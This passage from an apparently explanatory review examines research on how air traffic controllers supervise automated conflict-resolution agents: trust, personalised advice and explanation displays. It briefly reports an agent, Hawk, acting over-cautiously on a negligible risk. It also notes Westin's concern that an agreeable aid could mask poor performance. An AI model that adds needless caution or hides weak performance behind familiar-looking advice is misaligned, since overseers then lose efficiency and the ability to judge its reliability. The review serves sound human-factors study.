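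Ratings like these might one day help a system decide when to take on more of a controller's work, but they did not give consistent results even within one laboratory. *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), an earlier experiment by the same group, found that workload had no effect and that people who were generally less tired than average responded faster when their fatigue rose, but neither result held in 2025.

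### Does trust make people slower or better?

The two experiments differ most on trust. In the 2022 experiment, 102 students used the same solver. When their trust rose above their own average, they were slower to step in at the next failure, but only if their trust was average or high to begin with. Among the more trusting students, each extra point of trust meant a delay of nearly ten seconds. Most people would expect this, because someone who trusts the solver more has less reason to search for conflicts it has missed.

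In 2025, another 102 students used the solver, and their trust predicted neither speed nor detection. When the researchers combined their data with those of the students who used the highlighter, rising trust predicted better detection. Each extra point of trust multiplied by 1.36 the odds of catching a conflict the automation had missed, which would raise a student's chance of catching one from 80 to about 84 per cent.

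Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust helps when it is *calibrated*, meaning it matches how reliable the automation is. On this account, students whose trust rose had learned what the aid could do and could better predict when it would fail. The 2022 students' rising trust may have been misplaced.

This could be right, but the experiments can't confirm it. The aids missed two conflicts in ten in every scenario, so trust could not have risen because an aid had improved. Rising trust could have made students' trust more accurate only if they had been trusting the aid too little. It should therefore have helped students with low trust and harmed those with high trust. The 2022 results partly fit this pattern, since rising trust harmed only students with average or high trust. In 2025, however, its effect did not depend on how trusting a student was overall.

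An aid that works 80 per cent of the time also has no correct trust rating on a scale from 1 to 10. Students trusted the solver much more than the highlighter, although both missed the same six conflicts. They may have marked the highlighter down for colouring so many harmless pairs. If so, their ratings reflected more than how often the aid missed a conflict, and they needed to know that rate to catch its failures.

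One experiment tested more directly whether people catch more failures when their trust follows changes in an aid's reliability. It moved the aid's reliability through 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent, upwards for some people and downwards for others. How well their trust was calibrated had very little to do with their performance or with how many failures they detected. This counts against calibration as the main explanation, at least for changes of this size.

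Trust may not have caused the better performance. The researchers analysed trust, workload and fatigue separately, so students who were coping well might have reported more trust and less workload and also caught more conflicts. Chance may also have played a part. The combined analysis tested 24 relationships between ratings and performance and found four that were significant, where about one would be expected by chance. Trust was linked to better performance among students with the highlighter and not among those with the solver, but the difference between the groups was not itself significant, so the results don't show that trust helps only with simple aids. Until someone replicates one of the two findings, greater trust is not a reason to expect a controller to respond either more slowly or better.

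### A simpler aid as a backup

A controller who has a solver could also have a highlighter, which might reveal the conflicts that the solver misses. An experiment from the University of Western Australia, where Griffiths and colleagues also work, tested this combination on 192 people. The automation failed only once for each person. The researchers compared three groups with people who had only a solver:

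| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the conflict, compared with solver only |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and highlighter | Solver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Solver and highlighter | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 points higher |

People also detected the solver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner when the highlighter still worked, but when it failed too, they were worse off than if they had never had it. They had apparently come to use the colours to decide where to look and paid little attention to unmarked pairs, a pattern Meyer calls reliance.

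On these figures, adding a highlighter gains 8 points when it catches a conflict the solver has missed and loses 15 when it does not. To reduce missed conflicts overall, it must therefore catch more than about 65 per cent (15/23) of the solver's failures. This estimate is rough, because 8 points is only about four people if the groups were equal in size. The highlighter should still be judged on the conflicts the solver misses rather than on its overall reliability. If both aids use the same radar data and the same predictions of how fast aircraft climb, the highlighter could mark 99 per cent of all conflicts and still fail on most of those the solver misses.

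The last row of the table does not fit the lumberjack effect. People with only a highlighter had the lower degree of automation and did all the solving themselves, yet they were far more likely to miss the failure than people with a solver. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the two groups missed similar numbers of failures. The most likely reason is that their students saw six failures and could learn that unmarked pairs were not always safe, while the people in the table saw only one. The way an aid directs attention may matter as much as the amount of work it does, particularly the first time it fails.

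Researchers at the university have also tested tools that let people check the automation whenever they choose. These tools avoid one drawback of permanent highlighting, which constantly steers attention towards some aircraft and away from others. But when the automation fails silently, nobody has a reason to use them. Controllers would probably have to check at fixed moments, such as when accepting an aircraft, to catch failures they do not suspect.

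### How far do these results reach?

The failure rates in these experiments are far higher than any air traffic service would accept. The aids used by Griffiths and colleagues failed on 20 per cent of conflicts, and the one used by Thackray and Touchstone failed on about 8 per cent. People who see a failure every quarter of an hour learn to look for the next one. They often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so an average over six failures probably overstates how well they handle the first. A controller whose agent has worked faultlessly for two years would also be facing a first failure, with much more reason not to expect it.

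The use of students could distort the results in either direction. Professionals scan traffic more efficiently and know what a developing conflict looks like, which should help them notice one that the agent has missed. But they also handle more aircraft, and their work is not interrupted every three minutes by questions about how they feel. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a simulation closer to real working conditions, with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. It runs for eight minutes each with high automation, today's tools, and high automation that malfunctions. A 24-minute session cannot show how months of supervision affect a controller's vigilance or skills.

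Failures in laboratory studies are also usually random, whereas real ones tend to have causes. Controllers who know the cause, such as a wrong wind forecast, can predict which aircraft are at risk. But a single cause may affect many aircraft at once, and taking over a whole sector is much harder than taking over one pair of aircraft that the automation overlooked.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by observing professionals with a highly reliable agent, but such an agent rarely fails, so they would need an enormous amount of traffic. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that controllers miss fewer than 1 per cent of an agent's failures. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance of catching *n* failures in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 300. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the highest plausible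 miss rate at about 3/*n* after *n* successes and no misses. Controllers would have to catch all 300 failures, and if they missed one, the test would need about 470.

If the agent fails on one conflict in 1,000, researchers would need about 300,000 conflicts to observe 300 failures. That would take 15,000 hours of simulation at the pace of the 2025 experiment, which had 30 conflicts in 90 minutes. Researchers could get 300 failures from 50 sessions by making the agent fail six times in each, but the controllers would learn to expect failures. Giving each controller a single unexpected failure would preserve the surprise but would require 300 controllers.

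## Why do controllers reject sound advice?

The more reliable an agent is, the larger the share of rejected advice that is sound. If an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, a controller who rejects 5 per cent of its sound advisories and 55 per cent of its unsound ones will reject about nine sound ones for every unsound one. Controllers who reject sound advice at this rate gain little from the agent. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, reports that poor acceptance thwarted several earlier attempts to give controllers advanced software for detecting and solving conflicts.

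### Several safe answers to one conflict

Westin describes two identical aircraft that are flying at the same speed and will meet at a right angle. A controller can keep them apart in several ways. International right-of-way rules say that the aircraft with the other on its right should give way. Many controllers ignore that rule and turn one aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs little further monitoring. Others turn both aircraft slightly, which divides the delay more fairly. A controller could also send one aircraft in front of the other, though this adds distance and requires closer monitoring.

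Software usually looks for the solution that adds the least distance or burns the least fuel, while controllers tend to want one that takes little effort and still works if something changes. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), optimised solutions often seem erratic or robotic to controllers, who expect tidy headings and standard flows, and can be hard to put into the standard phrases controllers use on the radio.

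*Strategic conformance* is the degree to which an aid's apparent way of solving problems matches the individual controller's own. The aid's method is only apparent because the controller sees the proposed turn and has to guess at the reasoning. An aid could propose the controller's favourite turn for quite different reasons. Conformance also does not measure the quality of advice, since an aid that perfectly matched a careless controller would give careless advice.

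### Controllers who rejected themselves

Nobody had built an aid that could reliably imitate an individual controller, so the European research project MUFASA faked one. Its 16 participants worked at Shannon in Ireland. Most were qualified en-route controllers and three were finishing their training. On average, they had only two and a half years of experience. They first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Two weeks later, they worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised anything.

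Half of the advisories were replays of the controller's own earlier solution. The other half came from a colleague who had chosen a different aircraft, a different type of instruction or a different direction. All of them solved the conflict safely. Westin reports these results:

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
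| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers rejected 25 per cent of advisories when these matched their own solutions, compared with 43 per cent when they did not. They also responded a second faster to matching advisories, equivalent to about four seconds of real traffic because the simulator ran at four times normal speed. The differences in overall acceptance and response time were statistically significant, and controllers also rated their agreement with their own solutions higher. The thesis reports 512 advisories, but the procedure it describes would have produced 256, so the percentages may be less precise than they look.

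Traffic level affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution the advisory proposed. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin first suggests that busy controllers did not fully evaluate the advice, but later argues that they did, and that controllers with less to do had time to try alternatives. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because every advisory was safe, so a controller who accepted one without evaluating it got the same result as one who checked it carefully. The difference may also come from the particular conflicts used, since there were only two basic scenarios at each traffic level.

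The main finding has the same limitation, because the experiment measured how often controllers follow right advice but could not measure how often they follow wrong advice. The researchers had also told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Controllers who had to judge for themselves whether an advisory was safe might have responded differently.

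Even so, the controllers rejected 25 per cent of their own solutions. Either they no longer wanted to solve the conflict that way, or something other than the solution itself led them to reject it.

### Inconsistency, prejudice or the display?

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Controllers might be inconsistent, they might be prejudiced against advice from a machine, or the display might not have shown them why a solution made sense. The participants were 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine just starting on-the-job training.

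To test consistency, the researchers gave all 14 controllers the same right-angle conflict four times in disguise. How many counted as consistent depended on how the researchers described the solution. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven met a looser standard, under which a controller could turn either aircraft but had to send it behind the other, or in front of it, in at least three of the four attempts.

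That is weaker evidence of a personal style than it seems. If controllers chose between "behind" and "in front" by tossing a coin, each would have a 62.5 per cent chance of making the same choice at least three times out of four, so about nine out of 14 would pass this test. All five experienced controllers passed, which is more suggestive, but five coin-tossers would all pass about one time in ten.

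Westin later added the recordings from Shannon and concluded that controllers usually repeat their general plan but not its details. For instance, they are fairly consistent about which aircraft goes behind, but much less so about which way to turn and by how much. This is the most plausible explanation for the 25 per cent, because a replay copied every detail of a solution that the controller might have carried out differently on another day. The controllers had also seen how their first attempts turned out and may have judged some of them poor.

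The test for prejudice used only the five experienced controllers, who received some advisories labelled as coming from another controller and some as coming from automation. They accepted 19 of the 20, so the labels can have had little effect on whether they accepted an advisory. The one they rejected was a controller's own solution, labelled as automated.

Afterwards, the five slightly favoured the supposed human adviser. On a scale from one source to the other, their average answers leaned 6.6 per cent towards the human when asked which gave safer solutions, and 19 per cent when asked which gave solutions closer to their own. They also rated the automation as riskier, although both sources had given the same solutions. Two of the five gave neutral answers to every question, so these averages reflect the opinions of the other three. There may be a small bias against automation, but this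 experiment is too small to tell.

Two of the five said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate can hide disagreement. Controllers can also reject advice they believe is safe. These five accepted nearly every advisory, while the controllers at Shannon had rejected a third of similar ones. Their scenarios ran at half the speed and allowed 30 seconds to respond instead of 15, but nobody knows whether that explains the difference. Acceptance rates from one simulator are a poor guide to acceptance rates in another.

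The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were free of conflict at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed this for all possible speeds at once, which made it easier to see where the conflicting traffic was. The trainees found the fuller display more cluttered but said it helped them understand the proposed solutions. Which version they used made no difference to how many solutions they accepted.

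Participants accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style (77.8 per cent) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7 per cent). Westin and colleagues present this as a replication of the Shannon result, but a difference of two advisories could easily be chance, and their own statistical test found no significant effect.

### Personal advice from a machine

A later European project, MAHALO, tried to generate the advice with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested it on 34 professional controllers and analysed the results of 32. The 18 in Italy had an average of 21 years' experience, and the 14 in Sweden had an average of 16.

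Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advisory:

- *Personal* advisories followed the individual controller's own pattern. Six solutions per scenario were too few to train a reliable model, so the researchers worked out each controller's pattern from the recordings.
- *Group* advisories came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
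- *Optimised* advisories came from an algorithm that learned to keep aircraft apart with the smallest deviation from their routes and ignored the controllers' preferences.

Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an agent that handled the routine work. In each run, the agent detected one conflict and proposed a turn. The controllers could accept the turn, alter the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level. Only the controllers in Sweden could reject the advisory outright and move the other aircraft, so the Italian results show more about how controllers modify advice than about whether they refuse it.

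The researchers also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level, it showed only the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added a written explanation to the diagram, including the target separation. Each controller faced every combination of advisory and explanation in two conflicts, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

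| Site and conflict | Separation that the optimised advisory aimed for | Which advisories controllers agreed with most | How far controllers changed the planned separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Optimised | Optimised 0.5 miles, group 1.5, personal 1.6 |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised | Personal 0.7 miles, group 1.5, optimised 2.0 |
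| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group | Optimised changed most |

Personal advice did well in both Swedish conflicts, but in one of the Italian conflicts the controllers preferred the advice that took no account of them. The optimised advice was named for how the researchers produced it, and its content differed greatly between the sites because they had given the algorithm different options. In Italy it proposed small, early turns that left 6.6 or 7.7 miles between the aircraft. In Sweden it proposed acting later and left more than 10 miles, over twice the legal minimum.

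The Italian result may be compatible with strategic conformance, despite appearing to contradict it. Controllers also rated how closely each advisory resembled what they would have done. In the Italian conflict where they preferred the optimised advice, they rated it as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. Most controllers had varied their solutions when working by hand, so a pattern based on six attempts often represented them poorly. In each of the three conflicts where agreement differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they thought was most like their own solution.

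This finding supports the idea behind conformance but casts doubt on the method of personalising advice. It is not conclusive, because controllers gave both ratings during the same pause. A controller may have said that an advisory resembled their own solution because they liked the advisory.

### How far apart is far enough?

The controllers' preferred separation helped to explain their responses. When working by hand, some had left wide gaps between aircraft, while others had stayed nearer to the minimum. The researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice.

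With the full explanation, the two groups differed widely in the 134-degree conflict. In Italy, the typical controller in the closer group left the planned separation as it was, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. In Sweden, the typical change was 1.1 miles in the closer group and 3.2 miles in the other. Controllers in the closer groups also tended to agree more with the advice and to understand it better. The Swedish controllers were mostly reducing the separation, presumably because they thought 10.5 miles was wasteful, so controllers who overrule an agent do not always choose a more cautious solution.

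The evidence is only suggestive. Westin and colleagues decided on this comparison after noticing the pattern in the controllers' earlier solutions, and the groups had only seven or nine people each. They ran 84 tests, comparing seven measures at three levels of explanation in four combinations of site and conflict. Eleven tests were statistically significant, where about four would be expected by chance, and one of the 11 was in the opposite direction. Preferred separation probably matters, but the size of its effect in any one condition is uncertain.

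Separation is at least practical to personalise. A designer could let each controller set a preferred separation above the legal minimum and leave the rest to the algorithm. The controller would then need to provide only one number instead of hundreds of recorded solutions.

### More explanation, no more acceptance

The researchers expected fuller explanations to make controllers more favourable to the advice. They found no overall effect, and any trend was in the opposite direction. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, fuller explanations raised agreement with the group advisories but lowered it for the personal and optimised ones.

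The explanations included the separation the agent was aiming for, which made it easier for controllers to see when this differed from the separation they preferred. A controller who prefers a gap of seven miles might accept a turn shown as a simple line, but change it after reading that it will leave more than 10. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help controllers decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it. That seems right, since an explanation that raised acceptance of every advisory would also raise acceptance of the bad ones. MAHALO did not test whether its explanations helped controllers recognise bad advice, but other studies of explanation address this question.

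Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into guidelines and drew a bolder conclusion. They saw the greatest benefit in highly personalised advice with little explanation, and argued that controllers need no explanation as long as the system is doing the right thing. But in the experiment, personalised advice was "right" in that it resembled what the controller would have done. A familiar-looking turn may still be based on the wrong wind or level, and a controller at work also needs to know whether it is.

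### Less friction or a second opinion?

The case for matching the controller's preferred solution is strongest when several solutions are safe and none is clearly best. If a controller would turn the first aircraft and the agent proposes turning the second, the controller has to work out whether the unfamiliar solution is safe but gains nothing from the extra work. Doing this dozens of times an hour would be tiring. An agent that proposed the expected turn would save that effort and leave more time for the rest of the traffic.

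An aid that imitates the controller may be less helpful, because aids are useful partly because they can detect what the controller has missed. If a controller misses a third aircraft, a perfect imitation will miss it too. Controllers also work in pairs and hand traffic over to colleagues, so advice tailored to one person may puzzle another.

But an aid that differs from the controller does not necessarily provide a good second opinion. Suppose the controller's first plan is unsafe in 20 of 1,000 conflicts. One aid copies the controller. Another always proposes a safe solution but does not account for the controller's style, so it differs from 40 per cent of the safe plans and all the unsafe ones. A third accepts the controller's plan unless its own calculations show a danger. It detects 90 per cent of unsafe plans and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones.

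| Aid | Disagrees with an unsafe plan | Disagrees with a safe plan | Share of disagreements that reveal a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the controller | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | No disagreements |
| Ignores the controller's style | 20 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 5% |
| Objects only to danger | 18 of 20 | About 20 of 980 | 48% |

The second aid disagrees with every unsafe plan, but 19 out of 20 disagreements are only about style. Controllers could learn to dismiss its advice, as they could with a conflict alert that is usually false. The third aid misses two unsafe plans, but its objections deserve attention. An aid can therefore match the controller's style and still check safety independently. Westin similarly argues that a system with information about the controller's preferred solution can also detect when that solution is unsuitable, explain why, and justify an alternative.

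To work in this way, the aid needs information about what the controller intends to do. Existing "what-if" probes get it from the controller, who proposes a clearance first. In these experiments, the aid usually made the first proposal. In the test with the five experienced controllers, advice appeared after 20 seconds, whereas they had taken an average of 53 seconds to act when working by hand. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before the controller has decided, which probably saves effort. But the aid then has no plan to check, so the controller has to check the aid's proposal instead, and an unsafe proposal in the controller's own style may be especially easy to accept without enough scrutiny.

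Controllers in the MAHALO project seem to have wanted to keep checking the system's proposals. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project, reports that they were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions, but less keen to accept every proposal or to act on one without inspecting it first.

Westin and colleagues suggested, as a compromise, that a new aid first imitate the controller and then gradually introduce better solutions as trust grows. This could help controllers learn, but their early trust would come from familiarity, not from evidence that the aid was reliable. Westin later warned that an aid's agreeable behaviour could hide poor performance and asked whether it is ethical to influence people in this way. At the very least, controllers should know when the aid has stopped imitating them.

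Supporters of personal advice would need to show that it leads controllers to accept more sound advisories without also leading them to accept enough additional unsound ones to cancel the benefit. Researchers could test this by repeating the Shannon design with a few unsafe advisories, some in the controller's own style and some in a colleague's. If controllers caught both kinds equally often, the main worry about matching would be much weaker.

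Supporters of independent advice have just as much to prove. They would need to find cases in which the controller's first plan was poor and show that a different proposal led to a better one. If the controller rejects the proposal and keeps the first plan, the second opinion has not helped. Supporters would also have to count the time controllers spent examining harmless differences between the two plans, and any good plans controllers abandoned for worse ones.

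None of these experiments gave controllers more than a few hours with an aid. They show how people respond to an unfamiliar aid, but not whether the preference for familiar solutions would last after a year of working with it. Westin suspects that matching matters most when an aid is new, and that controllers later judge it more by its performance. Both sides would need longer trials to settle this.

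## Do explanations help controllers tell good advice from bad?

A controller who sees only "turn right 20 degrees" has to guess why the agent chose it. The display could also mark the aircraft that the turn avoids, draw the path it would produce, or add that a turn the other way would leave only 4 miles between the two aircraft. *Transparency* is how far automation shows what it is doing and why. In the MAHALO project, fuller explanations did not make controllers more favourable to the advice, but explanations might improve other things besides acceptance.

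### What an explanation is supposed to do

Designers may want an explanation to make controllers accept more advice, to help them understand the agent, or to help them follow right advice and reject wrong advice. A display can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others, though people often treat them as one. A persuasive explanation for an unsafe turn would make controllers more likely to accept it. A controller may also know exactly how an agent chooses turns and still not notice that the agent is working from the wrong level for one aircraft.

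| Aim | Measurement that fits | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More acceptance | Share of advice followed, or willingness to use the agent | Whether the advice was right |
| Better understanding | Whether people can predict what the agent will do, or say why it acted | Whether they use that knowledge when busy |
| Better judgement of advice | Shares of right and wrong advice followed, counted separately | The time and effort it takes |

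Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no verdicts that are right 90 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, people follow 80 per cent of its right verdicts and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they follow 90 per cent of the right verdicts and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. They then accept 86 per cent of all verdicts instead of 76, and 86 per cent of their final answers are correct instead of 78. But they catch only 50 per cent of the aid's errors, down from 60. The gain in overall accuracy may not justify the extra missed errors when following a wrong "no conflict" verdict can kill people.

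### Steering clear of another ship

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested two kinds of explanation on a task much like resolving a conflict between two aircraft. Students steered a ship that was converging with another. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade recommended turning or staying on course, and the students had eight seconds to choose. The rules of the road at sea, which the students had learned beforehand, favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but Caskade sometimes recommended turning left.

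In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students in advance that Caskade weighed the distance between the ships, the efficiency of the route and the rules of the road. The students followed 61 per cent of its correct left-turn recommendations. In an earlier experiment, where the aid ignored the rules, people followed 48 per cent. When an aid recommends breaking a rule, people may well suspect that it does not take the rule into account, and the explanation addressed that suspicion.

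However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of explanation, because the two experiments used different people and the researchers had changed the aid's calculations as well as the instructions. The students were also poor at telling right advice from wrong. They followed 72 per cent of correct turn recommendations and 68 per cent of incorrect ones, a difference that was not significant. This may still have been an improvement, since people in the earlier experiment had followed 85 per cent of the incorrect ones.

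The second experiment was better controlled. Half of its 56 students saw a confidence rating beside each recommendation. The ratings made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the distance between the ships. Students who saw the ratings followed 76 per cent of the right advice and 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 75 and 51 per cent for the others. The ratings may have led students to follow more wrong advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

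The researchers had expected students to lean on the aid more when problems were hard, meaning that a left and a right turn would leave similar distances. Instead, students in both groups followed it less:

| Problem | Confidence shown to half the students | Turn advice that was right | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 58% | 64% |

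Pharmer and colleagues suggest that students noticed more errors on hard problems, lost trust in the advice and so followed it less often. They measured trust only once, at the end, so they could not check whether it fell on those problems. The figures for medium and hard problems also resemble probability matching, in which people follow advice about as often as it is right.

The confidence ratings may have failed because they carried so little information. They ranged over 15 percentage points, while the aid's true reliability ranged over about 42. The aid was wrong on five of the 12 hard problems and on none of the easy ones, but a student who saw a rating of 67 per cent on one problem and 77 on another had little reason to treat them differently. The result is therefore stronger evidence against vague confidence ratings than against accurate ones.

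The paper's evidence on safety is confusing. Its discussion of the first experiment reports that safety was better than in the earlier study, but its general discussion reports no improvement. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong advice unexpectedly passed farther from the other ship (about 57 pixels) than those who rejected it (about 21 pixels). Advice counted as wrong if the recommended turn scored worse on safety, efficiency and the rules combined, so a "wrong" turn may sometimes have been safer. Alternatively, the two figures may be swapped in the paper. In either case, the study provides better evidence about which advice people follow than about how safe they are.

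### Why wrong advice still gets through

An explanation can help someone catch an error only if it reveals something they can check. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested explanations of this kind in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They had 131 students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the aid gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display added charts showing how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart.

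With the fuller display, students followed 91 per cent of correct advice, up from 86 per cent. The display hardly helped them catch the aid's errors, since they still followed 27 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 28 per cent before. Overall, their choices were about four percentage points more accurate. They also decided about a second faster and reported less workload and more trust.

One explanation, from signal detection theory, is that the students became better at distinguishing right advice from wrong but also more inclined to agree. Both changes led them to follow right advice more often, but the changes cancelled out when the advice was wrong. If the inclination to agree had stayed the same, better discrimination would have cut the share of wrong advice followed to about 23 per cent. The faster decisions suggest that some students read the charts instead of working through the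 map, although they had to compare the two to catch an error.

The same pattern appeared when Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six of their group's experiments with this task. On average, fuller explanations led people to follow more correct advice but not to reject more wrong advice.

Confidence ratings did not solve the problem here either, although they were more informative than Caskade's. Advice labelled "highly" confident was right 90 per cent of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat" confident was right 60 per cent of the time. Students followed 36 per cent of wrong advice in the first case and 26 per cent in the second. It is sensible to follow highly confident advice more often, since it is seldom wrong, but the ratings mostly changed how willing students were to agree and did not improve their overall accuracy.

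Some explanations are one-sided by design. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) develops *contrastive* explanations of ships' manoeuvres, which state why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. The software adds up each manoeuvre's penalties, such as those for collision risk, breaking the rules and leaving the planned course, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. It explains the choice by the penalty on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by the most.

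For the crossing pair of aircraft, turning the faster one might score 2 for risk and 3 for delay, while slowing it might score 6 for risk and 1 for delay. The agent would recommend the turn because its total is lower, 5 rather than 7, and would explain that the turn carries less risk without mentioning the longer delay. If a wrong wind forecast had made the agent underestimate the turn's risk, the explanation would be just as reassuring. A controller could catch that error only from other information, such as the wind the agent had assumed.

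### Experts and students

The students in these experiments had no expertise of their own with which to judge the aid's advice. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues compared experienced controllers with students who were about to finish their training. In their European project, ARTIMATION, 21 people tested three ways of presenting solutions to conflicts. The group is listed as 10 experts and 11 students in the abstract, but the numbers are reversed in the methods section. Most of the experts were instructors, and some were former controllers.

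The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best and recombines them. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use. They saw the proposals in three forms:

- The "black box" showed the new paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft, with no reasons.
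- The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what the controller would have to do if they delayed.

Every expert preferred the black box. They found it clear and quick to use, and said the other displays took longer to analyse. Six of the ten students who gave a preference also chose the black box, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Participants overall reported understanding solutions better with the black box than with the storyboard, even though the storyboard gave them more information.

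Students rated understanding, trust and acceptability higher than experts did, and they agreed with the proposed solutions more often. In the debriefings, experts tended to compare the agent's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better. Students treated the two as equally good, and several said they doubted their own solution when the agent's was different.

That openness would help students when the agent was right, but put them at risk of following it when it was wrong. ARTIMATION cannot show which effect matters more, because it recorded opinions, agreement and brain activity but did not test whether people rejected unsafe solutions. Experts who agree with the agent less often may be catching its errors or just sticking to habit.

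Familiarity may also explain part of the experts' preference, since the black box looked most like the tools they already used and they had little training on the others. Their brain activity suggested a more favourable first reaction to the storyboard, but the difference was not significant. Their practical objections are harder to dismiss. The heat map covered other information on the radar display, and participants worried that the storyboard would hold a controller's attention while other traffic kept moving. They had up to a minute to consider a single conflict and no other work to do, conditions that a busy sector would not allow.

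Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly, and using them in training, planning and later reviews. This is reasonable for displays as elaborate as these, but a simpler cue that a controller can take in at a glance might still help with quick decisions.

### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has tried cues of that kind. Carvell and colleagues assessed the project's agents formally. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) studied how well controllers could understand them. Controllers thought aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, handle simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while Falcon searches for an efficient set of complete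 routes for all the aircraft together.

For any selected aircraft, the display marked the *relevant aircraft*, meaning those that limited what the agent could safely do with it. Falcon's display also showed planned routes, and both agents had a running list of their recent clearances. Controllers already think about traffic in these terms, so they could compare the agent's view with their own.

The comparison let the controllers diagnose some of Hawk's mistakes. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered the risk negligible. They could see that Hawk was being too cautious and why. In another case, Hawk kept an aircraft on an assigned heading when they thought it could have gone back to its own route, but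 they couldn't see why Hawk had done so.

Hawk was generally easier to understand because its next clearance depended on a few aircraft that the display marked directly. Falcon could also respond to indirect effects. If one aircraft's route affects a second, and the second affects a third, Falcon may turn the first because of the third. Its display showed more of what would happen next, but controllers had to follow many plans at once to understand any one of them. They saw advantages in both. An agent that finds better solutions by considering more aircraft may also be harder to check for that reason.

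Controllers could understand an agent and see that it was keeping aircraft apart, yet still distrust it because they expected more than separation. One said they grew more negative each time the agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Such distrust can be sound professional judgement, because an agent that acts late may avoid every conflict in a simulation and still leave a controller less time if something changes. In such cases, a designer who measured the display's success by trust would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

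These findings are preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and the controllers only watched; they did not have to approve or reject clearances while running a sector. The sessions show that seeing the relevant aircraft and plans can help an attentive observer notice an agent's mistakes, but whether it would help busy controllers catch more bad clearances is untested.

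### When is there time to read an explanation?

EASA's definition of explainability covers the timing of an explanation as well as its detail. Timing was a main concern for the controllers in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held three workshops on CODA, an assistant that handles routine tasks and takes on more or less work as conditions change. The 13 participants from outside the research team included eight experienced controllers who worked as instructors.

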